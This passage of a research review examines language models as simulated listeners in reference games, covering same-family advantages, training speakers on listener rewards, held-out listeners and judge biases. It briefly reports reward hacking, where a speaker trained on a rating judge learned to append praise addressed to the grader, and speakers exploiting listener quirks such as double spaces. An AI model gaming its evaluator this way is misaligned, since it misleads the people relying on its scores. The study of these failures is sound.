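| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

When GPT-5.2 was the speaker, the GPT-5.2 listener started only 7 points ahead of human listeners. By the fourth round, the GPT-5.2 listener's score had fallen to 76.6%, while the trend for human listeners implies a total drop of about 46 points, to around 40%. Using GPT-5.2 in place of the human listeners would have produced a score that was slightly too high at first and almost twice the human figure by the end.

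Some of the human listeners' errors came from the speaker's mistakes rather than from misunderstanding. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so a listener who followed the description correctly put the wrong basket in the slot and lost the point. Skipping a basket can also cause several errors in a row if the listener keeps filling the slots in order. In one game, GPT-5.2 described the wrong basket in the third round, and in the fourth it returned to one that the listener had already placed. When the listener objected, it replied "got it" and gave another unsuitable instruction.

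GPT-5.2 also made this kind of mistake with model listeners, but sometimes the listener placed the correct basket anyway. In one example, which the researchers call inexplicable, the speaker seemed to describe a different basket from the target and the listener still chose the target. The listener could have guessed correctly or ruled out the other baskets. Whatever the cause, the accuracy score counted a false description as a success for the speaker. Separating bad messages from bad listening would require checking which basket each message described and scoring the listener against that.

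The conversations also differed. Some people asked GPT-5.2 questions at first but appeared to give up when the answers didn't help, and speakers introduced more and more new wording in later rounds. The decline therefore reflects the whole exchange with a poor partner, and people might have done better or worse if they had read the same messages outside the conversation.

### Pairs from different model families

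The researchers also paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each combination at most twice, so a single basket changes these figures by at least 4 points.

| Speaker | Listener | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
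| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |

All the mixed pairs ended with lower scores than the pairs of GPT-5.2, as we would expect from a same-family advantage. In the first round, however, Gemini was as accurate with GPT-5.2's descriptions as GPT-5.2 was. Claude scored only 25%, compared with 85% for people, so it may have had trouble with the board or the instructions, which the researchers had developed with OpenAI's models. They also gave Gemini minimal reasoning and Claude low reasoning, while GPT-5.2 had none. The experiment had no pairs of two Geminis or two Claudes, so we can't calculate *M*, and the low scores could come from models that played this version of the game badly with any partner.

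In other games, models from different families don't always struggle to work together. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested mixed teams in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other limited hints. When each model played with copies of itself, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams that mixed the two scored in between, as we would expect if skill determined the score. In *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2025) found that language models could cooperate with a wider range of teammates in a word-guessing game than earlier programs could. Neither game requires a player to recognise an ambiguous picture from a description, so a same-family advantage could still appear in reference games.

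### Why the two studies disagree about model pairs

Accuracy between two copies of the same model rose to 99% with tangrams and fell to 76.6% with baskets. Several differences between the games are more likely to explain this contrast than the studies' use of different models.

In the tangram game, a green box marked the target in every round, so GPT-5 could not lose its place in a sequence. In the basket game, GPT-5.2 had to work through a grid of 12 targets, and its mistakes with the order directly lowered the score. The model pairs also started at 56% with tangrams but at 92% with baskets, which left little room for improvement.

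Feedback was more useful with tangrams because both players learned the answer after every choice, while the basket players learned the answers only after placing all 12. The researchers may also have discouraged GPT-5.2 from using what it learned by writing in the prompt that the previous round's feedback showed "DIFFERENT baskets", although the same 12 returned in each round. They may have meant a different order, but a model that took the line literally had no reason to reuse an old description.

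Reasoning probably mattered too. GPT-5 used low reasoning effort, and GPT-5.2 did better in the fourth round in the few runs where it used the same setting.

The two studies therefore differ mostly on whether models can keep track of a game and learn from its feedback. In both, the models did not learn to be brief. Messages between copies of GPT-5 shrank by only two words, and pairs of GPT-5.2 used about 1,355 words in the first round and 1,384 in the last. People also did much better with each other than with the model in both studies.

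Earlier models did not typically match GPT-5's rise to 99%. *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* tested five models over six rounds, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96%, but according to Bingham, the model pairs did not develop shared names as the humans did. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (2025), three smaller or older models played 150 games with copies of themselves. Partners had to work out which photographs they had in common. The models came close to human accuracy but adapted their wording less efficiently. Copies of a model can thus reach high accuracy whether or not they learn as people do.

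### Explanations for a same-family advantage

**Skill at the task.** A model may simply be a better listener than people, in which case it should also do better with messages that people wrote. This could explain much of GPT-4o's lead on flags with five-word descriptions, since Qwen beat people too. It doesn't explain the results for CLIP, which did much worse than people with human captions, or for GPT-5's mixed pairs, which scored well below the average of the other two groups.

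**Tolerance of long messages.** People may skim a 58-word list of triangles or forget the beginning, while a model can use every detail. Wright and Suhr offer some evidence that length alone need not be a problem for people. Their participants found the target most often, 86% of the time, with the longest descriptions, which averaged 24.4 words. Accuracy was 75.2% with the original speaker's descriptions, which averaged 15.4 words, and 80.0% with a retrained speaker's four-word descriptions. However, even the longest descriptions were less than half as long as GPT-5's, and people did not have to read 25 of them in one game.

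Long messages may add to the difficulty, but they can't be the whole explanation. Stronger evidence of this comes from the tangram experiment in which GPT-5 wrote messages of human length and mixed pairs still did badly. In the basket game, people's accuracy kept falling after the first round even though GPT-5.2 used fewer words to describe the baskets to them. ClipCap's captions were only half as long as people's, yet people could hardly use them.

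Two copies of a model may notice the same details in a picture, describe them in the same words and make the same mistakes. This explanation fits CLIP and ClipCap best, because they shared an encoder. It also fits GPT-4o's large lead with invented words and the failure of GPT-5's short messages with people. The tangram researchers favour a version in which copies of GPT-5 share tendencies that come from their architecture, training data and prompt.

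The habits don't guarantee success, however. In Tang and colleagues' room game, GPT-4o found fewer targets with its own descriptions than with people's. Copies of GPT-5 also didn't understand each other well when they first described the tangrams. The tangram researchers take this as evidence that the copies developed new conventions during the game, and didn't just start with the same ones.

### Shared habits and adaptation to a partner

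Wang and colleagues designed a test that can help separate habits shared by all copies of a model from wording that two partners develop together. They combined rounds from two different games into "pseudo-pairs", whose players had experience of the game but not with each other. Both rounds had the same target, came at a similar point in the game and, where possible, had the same outcome and a similar number of turns. If partners adapt to each other, wording should overlap more in real pairs than in pseudo-pairs.

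When people played, about one in five turns in real games contained an expression that both partners used. The odds of this were 6.85 times as high as in pseudo-pairs, whose members had never played together. For GPT-5, the average shares were nearly the same, at 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in pseudo-pairs.

GPT-5 also barely shortened its descriptions when a piece was the target for the second time. Its average went from 72 words to 69, while people's went from 29 to 15.

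This is good evidence that copies of GPT-5 share a way of describing tangrams before they interact. It is weaker evidence that they don't adapt to each other, because GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as human ones, and almost any two turns that long would share some expression (a ceiling effect). A measure of how much wording the players shared did show a small difference between real and pseudo-pairs in the middle of the games.

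The comparison with people was also uneven. For GPT-5, the researchers matched the exact piece, and every session used boards from the same human game. For people, they matched only the shape's outline, so the two targets could differ in colour or size. As a result, human pseudo-pairs had fewer words they could have in common, which may have made people's adaptation look larger than it was.

Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-5's failures came late in the sessions, when a shared history should help most. But if those failures were the leaked tags that ended the sessions, each one had to come last, so we can't tell from their timing how GPT-5 used the history.

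Shared habits and learning may have worked together in the tangram game with GPT-5. Because the partners swapped roles, one player might describe a figure in the first block and the other might describe it in the second. Two copies would probably use similar words, so the listener could connect the new message with the answer it had already seen. In a mixed pair, the person might have called the figure an ice skater, which would help little when GPT-5 later described the same figure by listing its triangles. This would explain why the copies started low and improved quickly, but the researchers did not test it.

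The pseudo-pair test measures wording, but two players who use the same words can still choose different pictures. Nobody gave one pair's messages to a listener from another pair to see whether that listener found the target.

### Evidence that would decide between the explanations

Researchers would first need a set of fixed messages about new pictures, written without feedback or replies. They would collect these from people and from at least two model families, then give all the messages to people and to a listener from each family. *M* for the two families would measure the same-family advantage without the effect of general skill. Suppose listener *a* scores 90% with its own family's messages and 80% with those of family *b*, while listener *b* scores 85% with its own and 75% with *a*'s. The same-family average is 87.5% and the cross-family average is 77.5%, so *M* is 10 percentage points.

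If each of the four combinations has its own batch of messages, the standard error of *M* is about the same as that of a single accuracy. A margin of error of about 6 points therefore requires 200 messages per combination, which is enough to detect an advantage of 10 points but not one of 3.

Changes to the messages or the history could then separate the explanations further.

| Change | Result that would support an explanation |
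|---|---|
| Shorten the long messages, keeping the details that identify the target | If people catch up with the model listener, length was the problem |
| Have people reword the messages without changing their content | If the advantage disappears, it depended on shared wording; if it remains, the models probably choose or see the same details |
| Replace the listener's history with that of another pair of copies | If accuracy stays high, the copies share habits; if it falls, the partners had adapted to each other |

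The last change would make the pseudo-pair test measure understanding. It would work best if the two histories contained the same pictures and the same number of earlier messages about the target, so that only the partner differed.

Researchers should also report whether people and the model listener succeed with the same messages. None of these studies does so for messages written by a model.

If *M* between people and one model is positive, the advantage may be specific to that model's family or shared by models in general. Different families learn from similar text and pictures, so they may share some habits that people lack. Using a listener from another company would remove the part of the advantage specific to the family, but not the part shared across families. Detecting the shared part requires human listeners.

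## When the listener's score is used to train the speaker

A listener's score can also serve as a training signal. A speaker rewarded each time the listener finds the target can learn from thousands of games without any person reading its messages. This has produced speakers that people understand better. It also creates a new source of circularity, because the speaker learns whatever makes one particular listener choose correctly, and that may not work on people.

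### The training loop

The usual loop has four steps:

1. The program chooses a set of pictures and a target, and the speaker writes several different messages for that target.
2. The listener reads each message separately and chooses a picture. The listener itself usually stays unchanged, or "frozen".
3. Each message earns a reward, such as 1 if the listener chose the target and 0 if it didn't.
4. The program adjusts the speaker so that the rewarded messages become more probable and the others less probable. It then starts again with new pictures.

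In the simplest methods, a message *uᵢ* with reward *rᵢ* changes the speaker's parameters *θ* in proportion to

(*rᵢ* − *r̄*) ∇ log *π_θ*(*uᵢ*),

where *r̄* is the average reward of the messages for that target, *π_θ*(*uᵢ*) is the probability that the speaker writes the message, and ∇ log *π_θ*(*uᵢ*) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. If two of four messages succeed, the average reward is 0.5, so the successful messages get a weight of +0.5 and the others −0.5. If all four succeed or all four fail, every weight is zero and the speaker learns nothing from that target.

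*LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used this loop to train a small model to describe line charts. The listener is a text model, Qwen2.5-14B, that reads a description and picks the matching series from four lists of numbers. It answers four times, with the true series in a different position each time, and the reward is proportional to the share of correct answers.

Their results also show that a high reward can be misleading. When one speaker was trained with randomly chosen distractors, the listener's accuracy in training went 98% of the way from chance to perfect, compared with 87% for a speaker trained with distractors similar to the target. But when two other models acted as listeners, with similar distractors, they found the right series for only 70% of the descriptions from the speaker trained with random distractors and 80% of those from the other speaker. Training with random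 distractors was an easier task, in which stating the approximate level of the series was often enough.

### Messages that suit only the listener

The reward depends only on the listener's choice, so if a message succeeds through a peculiarity of the listener, training makes similar messages more common. For example, a few messages from Wright and Suhr's trained speakers contained only coordinates. Their listener, a version of the open multimodal model Molmo, had learned to read coordinates, but a person can't easily find an object from two numbers. Such messages made up at most 0.8% of any speaker's total.

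The danger is greater if the listener learns too. *Cooperative image captioning* (2019) warns that when the speaker and listener adapt to each other, their words typically lose their original meanings and confuse people. Freezing the listener prevents the two models from developing a code together, but the speaker can still learn codes that the listener already accepts.

A common safeguard subtracts a penalty from the reward when the speaker's choice of words differs too much from the original model's. Wright and Suhr removed this penalty from one of their speakers. Its reward was higher late in training, but its messages shrank to one or two tokens and it did worse in the final evaluation.

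A task with a right answer does protect against one kind of exploitation. Zhang and colleagues also trained a speaker on grades from a rating judge, using the same Qwen model. That speaker learned to end 99.9% of its descriptions with a paragraph addressed to the grader, claiming, for example, that the description was precise and complete. The speaker trained with the listener never did this, because praising a description doesn't help the listener pick the right series.

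### Putting a price on words

As in the summarization game of Stöpler and colleagues, a penalty for length can stop a speaker from adding every detail that might help. The simplest version charges for each word:

reward = success − *λ* · (number of words).

Success is scored 1 or 0, so an extra word is worth including only if it raises the probability of success by more than *λ*. If *λ* is 0.02, a word that raises that probability by one percentage point lowers the expected reward.

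Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026), in *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, trained speakers without a penalty for length. Each speaker saw one view of a scene, and a listener that saw no pictures had to answer a question from their messages. The prompt set a limit of 60 words, but the most accurate version used 108 and answered 35.2% of the harder questions correctly. Another version used 49 words, less than half as many, and scored 34.7%, half a percentage point lower.

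A length penalty can also start at a threshold. In *CapRL++*, by Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), the speaker gets its main reward when a text-only model can answer questions about a picture or video from the caption. A smaller length reward stays at its maximum up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. This discourages captions that list everything to cover every possible question, but shortening a 1,000-token caption doesn't increase the length reward.

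### Training on success and cost together

Vaduguru and colleagues found a way to reward brevity without choosing a value for *λ*. They wanted a speaker that shortens its messages as a repeated game goes on, as people do. The speaker and listener were both based on Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. In each simulated game, the speaker described four pictures over 20 trials, so each picture was the target five times.

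On every trial, the speaker wrote four alternative messages and the listener chose a picture for each. The program saved all four results for training, then picked one message at random and added it, with the listener's choice, to the game's history, which carried into the next trial. The researchers ran 500 games with photographs and 400 with tangrams, which gave 18,000 trials.

They then turned the results into preference pairs, each with a better and a worse message for the same trial. The better message was always the shortest one that had succeeded. They paired it with every message that was longer or had failed. Suppose the speaker wrote these four messages for the photograph of the cat facing left with the curtain closed:

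| Message | Words | Listener's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "the grey cat facing left with the curtain closed" | 9 | Target |
| "cat facing left, curtain closed" | 5 | Target |
| "grey cat on a windowsill" | 5 | Distractor |
| "curtain closed" | 2 | Distractor |

The second message is the shortest one that succeeded, so it is the better message in its pairs with each of the other three. The researchers also trained speakers with two simpler rules. Under the success rule, the first two messages would both beat the last two but would not beat each other, so the rule would not favour the shorter one. Under the cost rule, "curtain closed" would beat all the others even though it failed.

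Finally, they trained the speaker with identity preference optimization, which makes the better message in each pair more probable relative to the worse one while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. No pair compared messages from different rounds. The speaker could still learn to shorten its messages during a game, because a listener that has seen a picture described before can often identify it from fewer words.

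The main test used human listeners and new pictures. Each person played one game with the main speaker, which was trained on success and cost, and one with a comparison speaker. The researchers kept 63 photograph games and 60 tangram games with the main speaker.

| Change during the game | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | −41% | −29% |
| Success | +15% (16% in the body of the paper) | +27% |

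By the fourth repetition, people's response times had also improved, reportedly by 52% for photographs and 35% for tangrams. On the last repetition, people answered this speaker faster than they answered the comparison speakers.

Some of the increase in success may have come from the human listeners, who saw the correct answer after every trial and could learn the speaker's names for the pictures. The speaker trained on success alone was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% during the game. The combined rule therefore mainly made messages much shorter while keeping them understandable to people, which a private code between two copies of Gemma would not have done.

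A speaker rewarded only for brevity wrote short messages, but a GPT-5-mini listener found the target in photograph games at a rate close to chance. The researchers didn't test this speaker with people. They tested the tangram version with the same listener that had provided the training signal. Accuracy fell even though this listener was the one most likely to overstate it.

Several features of the set-up may have kept the messages understandable to people. The listener had learned from descriptions that people wrote, and the shuffled pictures prevented it from matching old messages to labels. The speaker also started from a model trained on human text and could diverge from that model only to a limited extent. The experiments don't show which of these features mattered most.

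Vaduguru and colleagues warn that the same method could reward a shopping assistant for persuading someone quickly by leaving out important facts about a product. A score based on success and effort covers only part of what a reader needs.

Earlier work had also produced messages that helped people. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) trained ClipCap to write captions that help a retrieval model find the target picture. ClipCap is the captioning program whose captions people could hardly use in the test by Dessì and colleagues. On one dataset, people identified pictures better with the trained program's captions than with the dataset's own captions, which were noisy descriptions from the web.

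### Training on where people look

Wright and Suhr wanted their speaker to learn from how a listener searches a picture as well as from its final choice. They trained a version of Molmo, the "gaze" listener, to predict where people look after each word of a description, using eye-tracking records of 16,982 searches. For comparison, they used ordinary Molmo as a "pointing" listener, which had to point to the object that the message described. The speaker was also based on Molmo.

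They tried five kinds of reward:

- **Final answer.** Every word earns a reward if the pointing listener, after reading the whole message, points inside the target's box.
- **Last point.** Every word earns a reward if the gaze listener's last predicted point is inside the box.
- **Any hit.** Every word earns a reward if any of the listener's points, from the first word to the last, is inside the box.
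- **First hit.** Only the words up to the first point inside the box earn a reward, along with the decision to end the message.
- **Shaping.** Each word earns a reward for how much closer it brings the listener's point to the box, and a penalty if the point moves away.

They used the last three rewards with both listeners, which made eight trained speakers in all. The original model was the ninth.

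They then tested the messages with two other listeners, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a group of people. The model succeeded if it drew a box that overlapped the target's box by more than 0.5. The people heard each message read aloud and clicked on the picture. The researchers drew 200 items from each of four test sets for them, collected three answers per item and counted a success if at least two clicks were inside the target's box. All three people agreed on 77.4% of items.

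To combine accuracy *A* and average length *L*, the researchers calculated each speaker's distance from human-written messages:

*d* = √( [(*A_H* − *A*)/(*A_H* − *A*₀)]² + [(*L* − *L_H*)/(*L*₀ − *L_H*)]² ).

*A_H* and *L_H* are the values for human-written messages, and *A*₀ and *L*₀ are the values for the original speaker. A negative term counts as zero, so a speaker gains nothing by writing shorter messages than people do. Human-written messages score 0 and the original speaker scores √2, or about 1.41.

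With human listeners, for example, human-written messages had an accuracy of 92.5% and averaged 3.4 words. The original speaker's messages had an accuracy of 75.2% and averaged 15.4 words, while those from the gaze speaker rewarded for any hit had 80.0% and 9.5 words. The gaze speaker's accuracy term is therefore 12.5/17.3 = 0.72 and its length term is 6.1/12.0 = 0.51, which gives a distance of 0.88.

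### Two listeners, two winners

The table orders the nine speakers by their distance with human listeners. The word counts come from the human test.

| Speaker | Words | Accuracy, people | Accuracy, Qwen | Distance, people (rank) | Distance, Qwen (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze, any hit | 9.5 | 80.0% | 51.8% | 0.88 (1) | 0.95 (4) |
| Gaze, shaping | 4.0 | 75.5% | 51.4% | 0.99 (2) | 0.87 (3) |
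| Gaze, last point | 11.0 | 77.7% | 54.3% | 1.07 (3) | 1.03 (6) |
| Pointing, shaping | 4.4 | 73.9% | 52.1% | 1.08 (4) | 0.86 (2) |
| Gaze, first hit | 4.2 | 73.3% | 54.2% | 1.11 (5) | 0.81 (1) |
| Pointing, final answer | 18.1 | 86.0% | 61.9% | 1.29 (6) | 1.41 (7.5) |
| Original speaker | 15.4 | 75.2% | 45.7% | 1.41 (7) | 1.41 (7.5) |
| Pointing, first hit | 2.0 | 66.8% | 46.2% | 1.49 (8) | 0.99 (5) |
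| Pointing, any hit | 24.4 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 1.81 (9) | 1.85 (9) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If *δ* is the difference between a speaker's two ranks and *n* is the number of speakers,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*δ*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 50.5)/(9 × 80) ≈ 0.58.

The most long-winded speaker came last with both Qwen and people, but the gaze speaker rewarded for the first hit came first with Qwen and fifth with people. Qwen's accuracy was 8.5 points higher with this gaze speaker than with the original speaker, while people's was 1.9 points lower. All eight trained speakers led to higher accuracy than the original when Qwen listened, but only five did when people listened.

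The exact correlation is less certain than the change of winner. Human accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points for each speaker, and the speakers ranked second to fifth are too close to rank reliably. But the speaker ranked first with human listeners was 6.7 points more accurate than the speaker ranked first with Qwen, and it had the lowest distance on three of the four test sets.

The distance formula also affects the ranking. Human-written messages were 17.3 points more accurate than the original speaker's when people listened, and 43.3 points more accurate when Qwen listened. One point of accuracy therefore changes the distance about 2.5 times as much in the human test. When speakers are ranked by accuracy alone, the correlation is 0.63 and the top two are the same with either listener, so Qwen was better at identifying the most accurate speakers than at judging the balance between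 accuracy and length.

Wright and Suhr suspect that the first-hit reward encouraged false positives, because the speaker gets it when the listener glances at the target, even if the listener then looks elsewhere. With this speaker, the gaze listener's predicted points stayed inside the target's box only 37% of the time after entering it. The figure was only 40% for the speaker that did best with people, although that speaker's longer messages may have compensated.

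The pointing speaker trained with shaping ranked second with Qwen as the listener and fourth with human listeners. It had learned to put double spaces in 53% of its messages, sometimes in the middle of a word. Wright and Suhr think the extra tokens gave the training listener more chances to move towards the target. The double spaces also disrupted the synthetic speech that people heard. People requested the text of 9% of this speaker's messages, compared with 3% to 5% for the other speakers. They might have had less trouble if they had read the messages from the start, so the speech program may account for some of the drop.

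The two most accurate speakers, by contrast, produced long messages that slowed people down. People found the target with 86.0% of the messages from the pointing speaker rewarded for its final answer, and with 85.0% from the one rewarded for any hit. These messages averaged 18.1 and 24.4 words, and people needed 8.8 and 11.3 seconds to find the target, compared with 3.9 seconds for human-written messages. In more than 40% of trials, people clicked before the speech had finished. The any-hit reward can directly encourage longer messages, because every additional word gives the listener another chance to hit the target.

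The most accurate speaker was right 80.0% of the time and used 9.5 words per message, while the briefest used four words and was right 75.5% of the time. The paper's abstract reports the 80.0% accuracy alongside the four-word length, although they came from different speakers.

Message length depended more on the reward than on the use of gaze. First-hit and shaping rewards produced short messages with both listeners, while a listener that predicted only the final point of a person's gaze led to 21-word messages. In the Qwen test, adding a penalty for each token to the final-answer reward cut its messages from 19.7 words to 9.5, while accuracy fell from 61.9% to 61.1%. This looks like a good compromise, but the researchers did not test it with people.

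A small amount of human writing worked even better in the Qwen test. Training the original model on about 88 human-written descriptions, 1% of the full set, gave 60.3% accuracy with an average of 3.3 words. Its distance of 0.71 was lower than any listener-trained speaker's, and further training with the gaze listener made it worse. Two of the four test sets came from the same collection as the descriptions, which probably helped. Still, developers who can get even a few dozen human messages should try training on them before building a training loop with a listener.

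### Held-out listeners

Testing a speaker with the listener used to train it shows only how well the speaker learned to score with that listener. A held-out listener, one not used to train or select the speaker, is a better test. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018) used an early version of this test, scoring captions with a second retrieval model that had the same design as the training listener but was trained separately. People also found the captions easier to tell apart, but the captions became less fluent.

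Selecting among speakers can exploit a listener even without training. If developers try 20 versions of a speaker and keep the one that scores best with Qwen, it may have won partly because its habits suit Qwen. Wright and Suhr never used Qwen to calculate rewards, but they did use their distance measure to choose settings before the human tests. They probably calculated that measure with Qwen, and if so, Qwen was not fully held out.

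In *ShapeGlot*, Achlioptas, Fan and colleagues (2019) used different listeners to choose messages and to score them. Their speakers described one of three chairs, and some chose among draft messages by keeping the one for which an "internal" listener gave the target the highest probability. For the automatic test, the researchers trained the internal listener on one half of the training data and the scoring listener on the other. They also tested the speakers with people.

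| Speaker | Held-out neural listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Images, no internal listener | 76.6% | 68.3% |
| Images, with internal listener | 92.2% | 78.7% |
| 3D points, no internal listener | 71.5% | 66.2% |
| 3D points, with internal listener | 90.3% | 69.4% |

The held-out listener's scores correctly showed that an internal listener helps, but they overstated the benefit. For speakers that saw images, the gain was 15.6 points with the held-out listener and 10.4 with people. For speakers that saw chairs as sets of 3D points, the gain was 18.8 points with the held-out listener, almost six times the 3.2 points with people. People saw ordinary images in both cases, which may have made the messages from the 3D-point speakers harder to use. The internal listeners in the human test had learned from all the training data, so a lack of data can't explain the lower human scores.

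Achlioptas and colleagues suggest that the similar design of the two neural listeners helped the speaker. Listeners of this design also started with the same pretrained image network and word representations, so they shared much of what they had learned even though the chair data was split between them. A similar image-based listener found the target for only about 78% of human-written messages, compared with 92.2% of the speaker's. It is a warning sign when a held-out listener does much better with a trained speaker's messages than with people's.

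### Why separate data don't make listeners independent

Two large models can share far more than the listeners in *ShapeGlot* did. Developers can fine-tune them on different games, but fine-tuning is a tiny part of their training. Before it, both models learned from much of the same web text and many of the same captioned pictures. They may also use the same image encoder or have learned from another model's output.

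Company names are also an unreliable way to tell whether two models are related. Wright and Suhr's speakers are based on a version of Molmo from the Allen Institute for AI, but its language model is Qwen2-7B, from the same series as Qwen2.5-VL, the model used to test the speakers.

A held-out listener can overestimate how many messages people understand if it shares a habit with the training listener. Suppose people understand 700 of a speaker's 1,000 messages, and another 150 succeed with the training listener only because of its habit. The speaker then scores 85% with the training listener. If the held-out listener has the same habit for 100 of those 150 messages, the speaker scores 80% with it. The five-point drop understates the problem, because the held-out score is still ten points above the 70% that people understand.

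Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing held-out listeners from two other model families, GLM-4-9B and Phi-4, while their speaker and training listener were both Qwen models. Training the speaker raised the held-out listeners' average accuracy from 55.0% to 70.9% on one benchmark and from 75.1% to 88.6% on the other. In a control run without the descriptions, the held-out listeners' accuracy was close to chance.

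The researchers also trained a separate program to forecast each series from its description, and its errors fell too. This test is useful because a message that merely suits listeners in a picking game has no obvious advantage in forecasting. But all these readers were models, so the results don't show whether people would find the descriptions clearer.

Even with a held-out listener, habits shared between models can affect the results through the choice of test items. Chaudhuri and Ghosh had a Qwen model and an InternVL model sort the same questions by whether answering them required several views, and the two models sorted only 60.9% of them the same way. On the harder questions chosen by the larger Qwen model, a smaller Qwen model scored 10.0 points lower when it had to rely on written messages than when it saw all the views itself. On those chosen by InternVL, it scored 2.2 points lower.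 Developers who hold out a listener should therefore also check which model selected the pictures and questions.

If a capable held-out listener does poorly with a speaker's messages, that is good evidence that the speaker has learned something specific to its training listener. Success with the held-out listener is weaker evidence that people will understand the messages, because both listeners may have succeeded through a habit that people don't share. Developers can use held-out listeners to discard bad speakers at little expense, then test the remaining speakers' messages on people and use their answers to correct the scores.

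## Biases of model judges that give ratings, and which of them affect listeners

Researchers have documented the biases of rating judges in some detail, and a simulated listener may share them because it is often the same kind of model with a different prompt. Comparing the listener's choice with a known target exposes some of these biases, since a listener that chooses a picture for a bad reason will often choose the wrong one. The comparison can't detect a bias when it leads the listener to the right picture.

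### Order of the options

A judge that compares two texts may favour the one in a particular position. To test for this, researchers show it the same pair twice, in opposite orders, and check whether its preference changes. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran this test on pairs of AI safety research proposals in *TASTE*. Reversing the order changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred proposal by up to 25 percentage points. For example, a model could give a proposal a 60% chance of winning when it is shown first and 35% when it is shown second.

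Averaging the two orders removes the direct advantage, and in this example gives 47.5%. But the models whose probabilities changed most with the order also tended to agree less with expert researchers, even after averaging. A judge whose probabilities depend heavily on order may have little else to base them on.

In a listener, order bias becomes a preference for one answer slot, like the preference for "left" in the colour games. Suppose a listener picks its favourite slot in a share *b* of trials, whatever the message, and has an accuracy of *a* in the rest. With *K* pictures and targets spread evenly over the slots, its overall accuracy is

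*A* = (1 − *b*)*a* + *b*/*K*.

With four pictures, *a* = 90% and *b* = 10%, this gives 83.5%. A second speaker with *a* = 80% would get 74.5%. Shuffling therefore keeps the two speakers in the right order but shrinks the difference between them from 10 points to 9. If the listener uses its favourite slot only when it would otherwise have guessed, shuffling corrects the average completely, because the favourite slot is then right as often as a random guess.

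Shuffling corrects the average over a batch but not the score of a single message, because the listener normally reads each message with the pictures in only one order. To score one message fairly, the listener has to read it several times, so that the target appears in each slot, as the listener for line charts did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

### Length

Researchers usually test for length bias by giving a judge a text and a wordier version with the same content. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) ran this test on five multimodal judges. Added length biased the judges more than a change of order did, and some strongly favoured the longer version.

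A related test in the same paper measured how unnecessary text in the question affects grades. The researchers added a detailed caption of the picture to the question and left the response unchanged, so the grade should have stayed the same. On average, grades moved by about 14% of the largest possible change, which is more than one point for a response that first got 9 out of 10. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, but grades from LLaVA-Critic 7B, which hardly varied between runs, moved by about 18%. The measure counts rises and falls alike, so it doesn't show that the extra text raised the grades.

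Length bias doesn't affect a listener directly, because the score doesn't depend on length itself. "Cat facing left, curtain closed" and a 60-word description of the same photograph both score 1 if the listener picks the target. This scoring still favours wordy speakers, because each additional detail is another chance to identify the target and the extra words aren't penalised. But long messages take people more time, and they slowed down Wright and Suhr's participants.

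Average word counts show part of this difference. Cutting every message off after 5, 10 and 20 words and running the listener on each version shows more of it. If the listener reaches 80% accuracy after five words from one speaker but needs 20 from another, the first speaker puts the useful details earlier, even if both speakers' full messages get the same score.

### Preference for the judge's own outputs

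*Self-preference* means that a judge rates its own outputs above texts from other sources that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), an early study of this bias, tested three language models on summaries. All three showed self-preference, and with simple prompts they could tell their own texts from others more than half the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models to become better or worse at recognising their own texts. Self-preference increased roughly linearly with this ability, which suggests that a model favours a text partly because it recognises the text as its own. To test other explanations, they also fine-tuned the models on properties that might have produced the same pattern.

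The bias also appears in newer multimodal judges. When Lee and colleagues had judges grade responses from three models, the judges tended to score their own responses higher.

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model compared with a much weaker one could correctly prefer its own answer every time, and early tests would have wrongly counted this as bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) criticises another common design, in which the judges and the models they grade come from the same pool, so each judge faces different rivals. In a pool of three models, the strongest has two weaker rivals and the weakest has two stronger ones, so even unbiased judges would prefer their own answers at very different rates. Giving every judge the same rivals removes this problem.

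Researchers also need an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings or cheaper labels from a third model. But a third model may share the judge's biases. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a 2025 study using such labels still didn't separate harmful self-preference, where the judge's own answer is worse, from legitimate self-preference, where it is better.

Legitimate and harmful self-preference are easier to separate clearly on questions with known answers. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is correct. The judge's own answer is correct on 70 questions, but it prefers its own on 80. If its answer is correct on 66 of those 80, those 66 preferences are legitimate and the other 14 are harmful.

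Even the 14 wrong answers of its own that the judge preferred don't prove that it favours its own writing, because a model that got a question wrong will often miss the same mistake in someone else's answer. To test this, the researchers could replace those answers with another model's answers that contain the same mistakes. If the judge still prefers 13 of the 14, authorship explains almost none of the harm.

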